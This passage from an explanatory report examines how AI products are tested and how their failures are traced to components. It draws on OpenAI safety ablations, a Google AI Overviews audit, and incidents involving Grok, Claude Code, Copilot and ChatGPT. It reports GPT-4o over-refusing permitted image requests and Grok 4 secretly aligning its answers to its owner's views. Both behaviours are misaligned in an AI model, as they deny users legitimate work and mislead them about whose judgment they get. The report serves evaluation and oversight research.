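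OpenAI also ran the same prompts on the previous version, Images 2.0, and 1.64% of them ended in an unsafe image. Neither new model's improvement on that figure was statistically significant. In its April card for Images 2.0, OpenAI had reported that about 0.9% of the images from adversarial prompts in the faster instant mode were unsafe and undetected. Images 2.0 scored quite differently on the two tests, so comparing 0.9% in April with 1.09% in September would wrongly suggest that ChatGPT had got worse.

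Flare made safe images slightly more often than Sunburst (79.4% of prompts), but it also showed slightly more unsafe ones (1.41%). These differences may be due to chance. Still, someone who judged the two models only by how often they made safe images would have preferred Flare, even though its final result was worse.

None of these figures measures over-refusal. Every prompt in the test was meant to break the policy, so a product that blocked every request would get a perfect score.

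End-to-end tests can check other standards besides safety. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) compares GPT-4o's built-in image generator with DALL·E 3, whose prompt rewriter was supposed to specify a wide variety of people. For requests that left the details open, such as "a doctor", 90% of the people DALL·E 3 drew were white and 86% were male, compared with 67% and 79% for the new generator. The rewriter evidently diversified the finished pictures less than OpenAI intended, and a test of the rewritten prompts alone could easily have missed this.

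OpenAI also tested for the opposite mistake, which embarrassed Google in 2024. It requested pictures of groups whose demographic make-up is historically known, such as the founding fathers, and counted how often the people shown matched it. DALL·E 3 matched 92% of the time and the new generator 97%.

### Switching off one component

The same addendum includes an ablation of the product's safeguards against forbidden images. GPT-4o could refuse to call the image tool, classifiers could block the prompt after the call, and further checks could block the finished image. OpenAI scored the product first with only the two kinds of blocking, then with GPT-4o's refusals added.

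| Test prompts | No unsafe output, blocking only | No unsafe output, refusals added | No over-refusal, blocking only | No over-refusal, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human red-teamers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Generated automatically | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Realistic scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the red-teamers' prompts, GPT-4o's refusals cut unsafe outputs from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. If the test contained equal numbers of forbidden and permitted requests, these refusals blocked about five permitted requests for each unsafe image they prevented. On the realistic scenarios, the refusals changed both rates by only 0.3 points. GPT-4o's extra caution therefore blocked far fewer permitted requests in ordinary use than among borderline prompts.

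The ablation also shows a disagreement between components. OpenAI judged both kinds of error against the same policies, so the additional over-refusals were requests that the policies allowed and the blocking components accepted, but the main model refused. An end-to-end test would have shown only that the product refused too much. OpenAI could justify a cautious main model as a first line of defence, but it would be harder to justify one that applies the company's policy more strictly than the components built to enforce it.

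OpenAI didn't publish the remaining combination, with GPT-4o's refusals on and the blocking off. That matters because a component's contribution depends on what else is running. The Images 2.0 card illustrates this well. In instant mode the model produced 3,112 images from adversarial prompts, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the policy. OpenAI then worked out which of those 685 the prompt check and the image check would each have caught. Its totals imply this breakdown:

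| | Image check caught it | Image check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check caught it | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| Prompt check missed it | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

If OpenAI switched off only the prompt check, 60 more unsafe images would get through, and if it switched off only the image check, 129 more would. Switching off both would let through 658 more, well above the 189 from adding the two separate results. The checks overlap, and the prompt check alone would stop 529 of the 658. Testers have to switch off overlapping components together as well as one at a time, because the separate results might make each component look fairly minor.

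This table also shows how often two safety checks miss the same images. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 20 of the 685 images (156 × 87 / 685). Both missed 27, a correlation of only about 0.08. Thinking mode, which reasons about the request before drawing, came even closer to independence, with 58 joint misses where independence predicts 56. One check examines the request and the other examines the picture, which may be why their misses overlap little more than chance would predict.

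The checks caught 87.5% of unsafe images in thinking mode, compared with 96.1% in the other mode. But thinking mode also produced far fewer unsafe images, and the share of all images that were unsafe and undetected was about the same in both modes, at 0.84% and 0.87%. Perhaps the model had already avoided the obvious violations, so the remaining ones were subtle. A safety team that tracked only its detection rate would have seen a serious decline, even though the product was about as safe.

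### One question, two components

Outsiders can run paired tests whenever both components' outputs are visible. The comparison of OpenAI's moderation endpoint with GPT-4o on hate speech was one example. Another is *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025). A featured snippet is a passage that Google takes from a web page and shows in a box near the top of the results. It often appears on the same page as an AI Overview, so the user gets two direct answers to one question.

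The researchers used 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care. They sampled 1,037 from a public collection of real Bing searches and made the rest by rewording 157 yes-or-no questions in three ways. They searched Google for all the questions on 8 and 9 April 2025, from New York and without logging in. An AI Overview appeared for 84% of the questions and a snippet for 32.5%. Both appeared for 322 questions, and three people judged whether each pair of answers was consistent.

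They found that 32.3% of the pairs were not. Someone who read only the sentences Google had highlighted would have met a mismatch more often, in 40.7% of pairs. The full answers differed in three ways:

- In 1.8% of pairs the answers were direct opposites, such as safe and unsafe.
- In 18.7% they gave numbers, times or likelihoods that didn't match. This was especially common for questions beginning with "when", where it affected 57.4% of pairs.
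- In 11.8% they differed in some other way that could mislead, for example by attaching different conditions to the same advice or by treating a risk as more or less severe.

These are rates of inconsistency and not of error, but there is a connection between the two. If two answers can't both be right, at least one is wrong, so

P(overview wrong) + P(snippet wrong) ≥ P(they can't both be right)

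The right-hand side is 1.8% if only direct opposites count as incompatible, and 20.5% if mismatched numbers do too. In the second case, at least one of the two features is wrong on more than 10% of these questions. The true figure is probably in between, because babies differ and two sources can give different ages for the same milestone without either being wrong. The test can't show which feature is wrong.

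A paired test also cannot reveal a fault that both components share. Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets included advice to consult a health professional. The features were fairly consistent on this point, but both may have omitted advice that parents needed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established which questions call for such advice.

The reworded questions formed a second paired test, since they put the same question to the same product. A neutral version might ask whether infants can have juice, another whether juice is safe for them, and a third whether it is unsafe. The overviews' answers didn't lean towards the assumption in the question. This is mildly reassuring about how Google handles loaded questions, whether or not a rewriter alters them first.

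The wording did affect which components appeared. Snippets appeared for 48% of the negative versions and 25% of the neutral ones, and overviews appeared for 87% of the negative versions and 76% of the positive ones. Hu and colleagues could compare the tone of the answers only for the 118 questions where Google showed an overview for all three versions.

### Tracing a failure to its component

When a test reveals a failure, the developer has to decide which component to fix. If it has saved every stage's input and output, it can correct one stage's output and rerun the later stages. Suppose ChatGPT tells a healthy user to be careful because they take warfarin. An engineer changes the stored memory from "user takes warfarin" to "user's father takes warfarin" and reruns the conversation. If the warning disappears, the component that wrote the memory caused the error.

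In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. A change at any of three points could have prevented Google's glue pizza answer, so the definition selects the earliest. But the earliest error isn't always the best one to fix. For example, a main model that recognises jokes would also help with other satirical pages.

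Rerunning a long task many times is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model could find the decisive error from the log alone. They collected failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together, and had people label the agent and the step responsible. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%. Today's much better models would probably score higher. But a diagnosis from the log is still a guess about what would have happened if one step had been different, and a rerun can test that guess.

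Sometimes a failure goes unnoticed. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a product that retrieved documents and answered questions from them. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines precision with completeness, fell from 0.82 to 0.59. Nobody noticed the drop for 11 days, while every component kept passing its health checks.

The cause was a rebuild of the search index that changed how the system normalised its vectors. Normalising usually means scaling every vector to length 1. Many retrievers then rank documents by q · d alone, because dividing by the lengths no longer makes any difference. If a rebuild leaves out the scaling, long vectors gain an unfair advantage. Take a query vector of length 1 and these two documents, with invented numbers:

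| Document | Cosine similarity to the query | Vector length | Score q · d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Irrelevant | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |

The irrelevant document now ranks first. The retriever still returns results quickly and without an error message, and the main model writes a fluent answer from whatever it receives. In the real case, the main model's answers were confident and wrong.

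Paul and Nandy studied 150 incidents, from open-source projects and from companies they don't name, and concluded that such systems fail at the boundaries between components, not within them. Their own example supports this only in part. The health checks they describe measured speed and error rates, which have little to do with the quality of the documents. A daily test of the retriever alone, with a fixed list of questions and a check of which documents came back, would probably have caught the drop on the first day. The example does show that a component can pass every check its owners have chosen and still ruin the work of the next one.

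Paul and Nandy also ran fault-injection experiments, in which they deliberately degraded parts of a six-component system to measure how well various protections worked. A developer could test its tracing the same way, by breaking the retriever without telling the engineers on duty, then recording how long they took to notice and whether they blamed the right component.

### Testing the model alone

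OpenAI's Model Spec Evals, its published test prompts for the Model Spec, examine only the main model. This means fewer things can change between runs, and a failure must come from the model or the grading. But a main model could handle the warfarin question well in such a test while the product's input check blocked the same question from real users.

OpenAI could run the same prompts through ChatGPT itself and compare the two sets of results. (Its assessment of GPT-Live already included tests both with and without delegation.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model follows the Spec on 95% of prompts and the product on 91%. The other components then lower the rate by four percentage points overall, but they might have caused violations in seven answers out of every hundred and corrected three others. OpenAI would need to compare the results prompt by prompt to find the seven.

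### Evaluating the cascade

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need to Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that auditors mostly test either the model in isolation or the finished application as a black box. Testing the model alone leaves out the other components. Testing the application captures the outcome but doesn't explain what caused it or who should fix it. They propose that auditors study the cascade, meaning how each component's output changes what later components do.

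The main example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service predicts a mental health crisis. Another model writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the system files a formal report. The database supplied relevant messages, the outside service's prediction may have been reasonable, and the last model did what the crisis plan required, but together they turned a passing remark about stress into a workplace health case.

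An end-to-end test could detect the unwanted report if the tester thought to look for one. To study the cascade, an auditor might keep the employee's message fixed and vary only what the database adds. If the crisis prediction appears with the messages about deadlines and disappears without them, the problem comes from combining them with the employee's message. Neither the database's owner nor the outside service would find this problem by testing only its own part.

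Neumann and Singh sort the changes components make into five types. Components can add information, alter how the model behaves, bring in facts about the user, remove or suppress material, or change how the result looks. These changes can reinforce one another or cancel out. To explain why they are hard to trace, Neumann and Singh compare some systems to a salad, from which a cook can pick out one ingredient, and many AI systems to a blended soup, in which a bad taste may come from the combination rather than any single ingredient.

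The paper also points out that the number of components depends on who is looking. An outside auditor might treat a moderation service as one component, while the company that runs it sees a model, filters and queues of human reviewers. An ablation by the auditor could therefore show that the service caused a wrongful block, but not which part of the service was responsible.

The proposal is persuasive about what current audits leave out, but much less so about how much testing it would require. Six components that a tester can switch on or off allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and each combination needs enough prompts to give a reliable score. Many products also choose their components while they run. Neumann and Singh expect AI agents to make this more common, because an agent may pick a different tool each time it does the same task. An auditor probably can't test every combination, and would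 do better to start with the ones that users meet most often and those that could do the most harm.

### Hidden components, test prompts and later versions

Outsiders can't switch off a component they don't know exists. Hu and colleagues discovered one almost by luck, when they found 157 overviews in the code of Google's results pages that Google had generated and then hidden from users. Counting these, Google had produced an overview for about 95% of the questions and withheld roughly one in nine of those overviews.

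The hidden overviews were worse than the visible ones. About 16% had low relevance to the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones, and only 31% agreed with the snippet on the same page, against 67%. Many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Some rule or model was evidently screening the overviews, and it seems to have helped. If Google had deleted the hidden text from the page, an outside tester would have credited the main model with avoiding bad answers that another component had filtered out.

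Testers can also go wrong by treating adversarial prompts as the worst case. In the GPT-4o addendum, OpenAI found more unsafe outputs on realistic scenarios (6.8%) than on red-teamers' prompts (2.9%), even with every safeguard running. This suggests that the red-teamers' prompts were not the hardest test for the product. The realistic set covered many kinds of forbidden content, so the 6.8% figure doesn't measure how often everyday requests produced something unsafe.

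Converting a failure rate on adversarial prompts into a number of harmful images requires knowing how often people send such prompts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now make 4 billion images a week with its tools. If one request in 10,000 resembled the September test prompts and 1.09% of those succeeded, users would see about 4,400 unsafe images a week. If one request in 100 did, the figure would be about 440,000. OpenAI can estimate the share of such requests from its own traffic, but the Images 2.5 card doesn't include it.

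Products also change after developers test them. OpenAI launched Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, eight weeks after it published the card for version 2.5. The new version can make short animations, which may need a different kind of check because frames that are harmless individually could together show something forbidden. OpenAI published separate safety evaluations in the card for Images 2.6, so the 1.09% applies to version 2.5. The safeguards can also change between versions because OpenAI keeps retraining the safety model that checks the images.

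Running the same prompts after every change would show whether the product was getting better or worse, as OpenAI's rerun of Images 2.0 did on a small scale. But a fixed set of prompts goes out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards, and a developer that keeps correcting the failures it finds with them will gradually fit its product to the test.

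## What published incidents show

Incidents reveal failures that testers didn't think to look for, because users put products into situations that no tester planned. But the public usually learns of an incident from a screenshot or news story about what the whole product did, so tracing the failure to one component takes further evidence.

### Four kinds of evidence

- A company's root-cause statement names the component or change at fault. Only the company can inspect everything, but it also has an interest in the answer.
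- A reproducible test is a request that other people can repeat to get the same fault. It is most useful if the tester can vary one component and keep the rest fixed.
- Logs record what the product did at each step, such as which searches it ran. They are good evidence about particular sessions but don't show how common a fault is.
- Outside inference works from the product's answers, leaked instructions or similar products.

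Outsiders' inferences about what caused an incident are the weakest evidence, because a vague enough explanation fits anything. McGregor wrote that hidden rules, earlier messages or the statistics of human speech on the internet could explain every response in Bing's strange conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose. That is probably true, but the same three causes could explain almost any other conversation.

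The value of a company's statement depends on how easily it could get away with a wrong one. Suppose a reader thinks the main model and the components around it are equally likely to have caused a failure. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a company blames the surrounding components 95% of the time when they are at fault, and 50% of the time when the main model is. The chance that such a statement is right is then

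0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.66

That is only a modest improvement on 50%. A company that gives details outsiders can check takes a bigger risk if it blames the wrong component. If that risk cuts the 50% to 10%, the chance that the statement is right rises to about 90%.

This table grades how firmly the evidence identifies a component. The first five cases appeared in earlier sections.

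| Case | Component blamed | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's question about feelings, 2023 | Instructions for suggestions, or a filter | Leaked instructions | Weak |
| Gemini's pictures of people, 2024 | Rewriter | Outside inference | Weak |
| AI Overviews on rocks and glue, 2024 | Source selection and main model | Google's statement and the source pages | Fair |
| Apple's news summaries, 2024–25 | Summariser | Comparison with the original alerts | Strong |
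| Allan Brooks's conversation, 2025 | Classifiers that triggered no action | Transcript and a later test | Fair |
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Instructions to the main model | xAI's statement | Fair |
| Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025 | Code that added old instructions | xAI's statement | Fair |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views, July 2025 | Main model | Repeated tests, search logs and xAI's statement | Strong |
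| Copilot and confidential emails, 2026 | Code that selects emails | Microsoft's notice to customers | Fair |
| Claude Code's decline, 2026 | Product settings, code and instructions | Anthropic's detailed statement and users' logs | Strong |
| ChatGPT's goblins, 2026 | Training of the main model | OpenAI's detailed statement | Strong |

### Grok and the unauthorised change, May 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people who mention it in posts on X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up the far-right conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including one about a baseball player's statistics.

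xAI's explanation, which 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reproduces, was that somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. (The prompt here is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.) The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI disclosed neither the wording nor who was responsible.

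xAI restored the earlier prompt. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company also promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

Journalists at two outlets independently confirmed the behaviour, but outsiders couldn't confirm the cause because xAI published the restored prompt and not the one that had produced the posts. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that X appeared to have systematically deleted the replies. Still, the behaviour started and stopped abruptly, which fits an edited instruction better than retraining.

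A prompt edit explains less of the change in Grok's answers earlier that year. In February, xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee for an instruction that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation. The Decoder reported that Grok's answers on the subject stayed softer after xAI removed the instruction. In April, Grok still didn't repeat its old criticism, though xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected retraining or some other hidden control. xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for transparency about those controls too.

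### Grok and the old instructions, July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated "an upstream code path", code that runs before the main model and affects what it reads. The update unexpectedly added discarded instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

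xAI then ran ablations on the wording and blamed three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI said that these led Grok to ignore its core values in order to engage users, and to reinforce hateful views already present in a thread. It removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

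This is a much better account than the one in May, and ablation is the right method. But xAI gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often Grok still produced such posts with each passage removed.

Even if the account is accurate, it doesn't rule out a fault in the main model. None of the three passages mentions Jews or Hitler, and a well-trained model can match the tone of a thread without praising a genocide. The day after the posts, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes a weakness in the model. Both explanations may be right. The code update was the decisive error by Zhang and colleagues' definition, since it came first, but a more robust model would also have protected xAI from the next bad instruction.

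Instructions that xAI had published may instead explain the posts. PolitiFact noted that over the preceding holiday weekend the company had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The timing slightly favours xAI's account, since the posts came within a day of the code update. xAI apparently removed the published line from Grok 3 after the posts but included a similar one in Grok 4's instructions days later, so it evidently didn't consider the line too dangerous for the new model.

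Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, checked xAI's account against its published prompts and found that the passage about offending people had never appeared in them. This is consistent with xAI's account, because the discarded code may never have been in the public collection. But it also means the public couldn't see the instructions xAI blamed in July, despite the transparency it had promised in May.

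xAI was nevertheless publishing more than its main competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded no such transparency from OpenAI or Google DeepMind for their frontier systems.

In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked which of the promised checks xAI had put in place and whether its tests before the May and July updates had given any warning. Published test results would have helped answer the second question, but xAI released Grok 4 that same week without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported, and gave no details of its internal evaluations.

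### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

Within days of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering a disputed question. Willison bought a subscription and reproduced this on his first attempt (*Grok*, 2025). He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. The displayed steps included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and Grok answered "Israel".

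Grok did not search for Musk's views every time. Willison saw two other examples where it did, but in a third case it searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran several general searches and wrote a long comparison. The Decoder reported similar searches on abortion and immigration, but none when someone asked about the best type of mango.

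Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in Grok's prompt or in the description of its search tool, both of which Grok would repeat on request. He guessed that Grok used Musk's opinions as a guide to its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner.

xAI confirmed most of this on 15 July. By its account, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. The model had learned a loyalty that nobody had written down, and it contradicted the written instruction to find sources representing all parties.

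xAI responded by adding an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis". It would be easy to conclude from this that the prompt had been at fault. But The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes a developer's note in the prompt saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Companies can change a prompt in minutes, so the location of the first repair says little about the location of the fault.

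Coverage of the July posts also became source material for another failure, as coverage of the glue on pizza had. When people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its name. Willison (2025) identified the fix, an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's own identity.

Tests by outsiders can mislead. A user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, refused to reveal its prompt, which looked like deliberate secrecy. Willison later added that the interface might have failed to display the tags in the prompt, in which case the fault would be in the interface rather than in the model or its instructions.

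### Root-cause reports in 2026

The most thorough recent report is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and for about a month users had complained that it was getting worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product:

1. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long delays could make the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
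2. On 26 March it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made this happen on every later turn as well, so Claude went on working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
3. On 16 April it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools, and to keep most final responses under 100. It withdrew the instruction four days later.

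Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. This was a natural ablation, because the API provides the models without the surrounding product.

The third change is a clear case of conflicting standards. Anthropic had noticed that its new model, Opus 4.7, wrote a lot and that this made it better at hard problems, but the product instructed it to be brief. Anthropic found no harm in weeks of testing. It later removed lines one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

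The bug in the second change had also got past human and automated code reviews and end-to-end tests, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. Many of Anthropic's staff also used versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one.

Users had better evidence than usual because they could analyse their own session files. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Her results matched the symptoms Anthropic described, but tracing those symptoms to particular product changes also required knowing what Anthropic had changed and when.

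Microsoft has disclosed much less about a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Organisations can set a policy that stops Copilot from using emails labelled confidential. On 3 February 2026 Microsoft told customers that a "code issue" had let Copilot pick up such emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. If Microsoft is right, the main model worked properly but received text that should have been withheld from it.

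Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes an outside test in which the author sent a confidential email about an invented Project Bunny and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. Microsoft had already repaired the author's system by then, so the test is evidence that the repair worked but doesn't show what caused the fault. The author asked whether the fault had always existed or a later change had introduced it, and called for a full report.

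In OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company blamed the training of its main model. ChatGPT had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. A personality setting called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. Per response, that is

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many as in the rest of ChatGPT. An outsider with those figures would probably have blamed the instructions for the personality, and OpenAI agrees that they were part of the explanation.

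Mentions of goblins also increased in responses generated without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI found that the reward used to train the Nerdy personality favoured answers that mentioned creatures, and that the habit had spread to the model's general behaviour. Some of those answers then became training data, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March, but GPT-5.5, which never had it, mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. Switching off the component where a fault appears may therefore not remove the fault if the company has already trained the main model on that component's output.

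### RealHarm's 68 conversations

Single cases don't show which failures are typical. For *RealHarm* (2025), Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites. They kept the 68 text conversations that had credible evidence, such as a plausible screenshot or confirmation by a reliable news organisation, and that could harm the company deploying the system. GPT-4o drafted a corrected version of each conversation, and people edited it.

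Reputational damage was the main harm in 87% of cases. Legal liability accounted for most of the rest, and financial loss for only two cases. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge that public reports probably exaggerate the share of reputational harm, because any incident that reaches the press has already caused some embarrassment. Misinformation was the most common type of failure, at more than a third of cases. The company made no operational change in 69% of cases, and 12% ended in a complete shutdown.

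*RealHarm* attributes 76% of incidents to "model flaws", 15% to deliberate abuse and 9% to technical flaws. These categories don't distinguish between a product's components. Each public entry gives a type of failure, a short description of the product and the conversation, with everything the product wrote labelled "Agent". One entry, from Roose's conversation with Bing, includes a vivid answer about a "shadow self" and a stock reply directing him to bing.com, after which he asks to see the answer that Bing had just deleted. A filter probably supplied the stock reply, but the entry labels both messages "Agent".

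Le Jeune and colleagues then tested whether ten moderation systems would have flagged the conversations. For comparison they gave three general models a list of the failure types and asked them to do the same. These are some of the results:

| System | Unsafe conversations flagged, out of 68 | Corrected versions flagged, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 8 | 0 |
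| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o, given the failure types | 61 | 5 |

LLM Guard caught more than any of the other nine moderation systems, but it also flagged half of the harmless versions. OpenAI and Perspective scored low partly because a filter that looks for hate or violence can't detect that an airline's chatbot has invented a discount.

For systems that couldn't process a whole conversation, the researchers counted an unsafe conversation as caught if any message triggered the filter, including the user's. In the corrected, safe versions, they checked only the AI's messages. A filter that reacted to provocative questions would therefore be credited with catching unsafe conversations but not penalized for flagging safe ones, so some of these results are probably too high. GPT-4o did far better, but it had been told which failures to look for and had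 drafted the corrected versions itself. Flagging a conversation also prevents harm only if the product acts on the flag, as the Brooks case showed.

### What incident records leave out

Public databases tend to describe the product and the harm. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) treats Copilot as one AI system, though its AI-generated summary mentions a bug that bypassed the policy on confidential emails. Titles in the AI Incident Database, such as one about an Air Canada chatbot's false discount claims, also name products. Le Jeune and colleagues cite a scheme for adding technical causes to that database's incidents, but it can add only causes that the original reports contain.

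The same problem would make any legal duty to report incidents less useful, in the EU, California or elsewhere. If a company reported only the product and the injury, regulators could not tell whether the cause was a bad retriever or a badly trained main model. They would need to know which component failed, what had changed and how the company had confirmed it.

Very few reports give the number of people who used the product without trouble. One exception is InfoQ's (2025) account of three faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, on 31 August, a routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. This figure is a peak, not an average, so it can't be compared directly with a failure rate from a test.

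Companies may also prefer to blame a stray piece of code or a single employee, since that sounds easier to fix than a badly trained model. But even honest reports could favor such explanations, because a code change has a date and engineers can undo it and watch the fault disappear. Habits from training grow gradually and can take longer to trace. OpenAI, for example, first measured the goblins in November but traced them to a reward only months later. RealHarm probably has the opposite bias, because someone who sees only a conversation will tend to blame the model that seems to be speaking.

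## Ways to hold all the parts to one standard

Tracing a failure to the component that caused it lets a developer fix that failure. Preventing the next one requires a method that covers several components at once. The developer can give the components one written policy, train them together, use fewer models, or set rules for releasing changes.

### Classifiers that read the policy

A conventional safety classifier learns its policy only from labelled examples, so changing the policy requires retraining it, as happened when Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier.

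OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an alternative, a classifier that takes a written policy and a piece of text, reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The company released it that October as two models anyone can download. A developer can edit the policy and enforce the new version immediately, and can give the same document to the main model. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies for the classifier.

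OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the classifier received several policies at once and scored only if it judged the text correctly under all of them. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time, the smaller one 43.6%, and OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, 52.2%. These figures understate accuracy on individual policies. With five policies and independent errors, a classifier that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time. On an older OpenAI test set, the larger and smaller models both had an F1 score of 82.9%. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than one that reasons from the policy.

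Reasoning also takes time. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) timed the smaller OpenAI model against several others, including a policy-reading classifier they built at the bank Capital One.

| Classifier | Seconds per example | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, fixed categories | 0.83 | 74.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low reasoning | 8.12 | 90.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium reasoning | 22.12 | 90.0% |
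| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high reasoning | 62.97 | 82.0% |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 2.64 | 89.3% |
| AdaGuard, reasoning only about hard cases | 7.45 | 90.3% |

Faster hardware would shorten all these times, but eight seconds is far too long to hold up every chat message. The OpenAI model was most accurate at its lowest reasoning setting.

For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier and sends only the relevant messages to Safety Reasoner. If the classifier takes 0.05 seconds and passes on 5% of messages, and Safety Reasoner takes 8 seconds, the average delay is 0.05 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.45 seconds. OpenAI also runs some checks while the user is reading the answer. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some OpenAI launches. The classifier also doesn't read the policy, and if it fails to pass on a relevant message, Safety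 Reasoner never checks that message against the policy.

Newer designs are quicker. *Jev-Guard* (2026), which checks AI agents' actions against rules a developer can edit, completes a full review in about 240 milliseconds.

### Whether two models apply the same text alike

A classifier's verdicts can depend very little on the policy it is given. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy and ran the classifiers again, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a classifier built for custom policies, switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, switched in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. Reordering the rules, which should make no difference, cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

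The study didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, which may do better because it is a reasoning model. But a developer who relaxes a rule can't assume that the classifier has stopped enforcing it. Any team could test this with little effort by deleting each rule in turn and checking that the verdicts change.

Models that do follow the text may still interpret it differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole Model Spec and asked whether various answers complied with it. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.42. In simplified form it is

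κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. These figures imply a C of about 0.48, so the judges closed less than half of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. The scenarios set legitimate values against each other, and agreement on everyday questions is probably higher.

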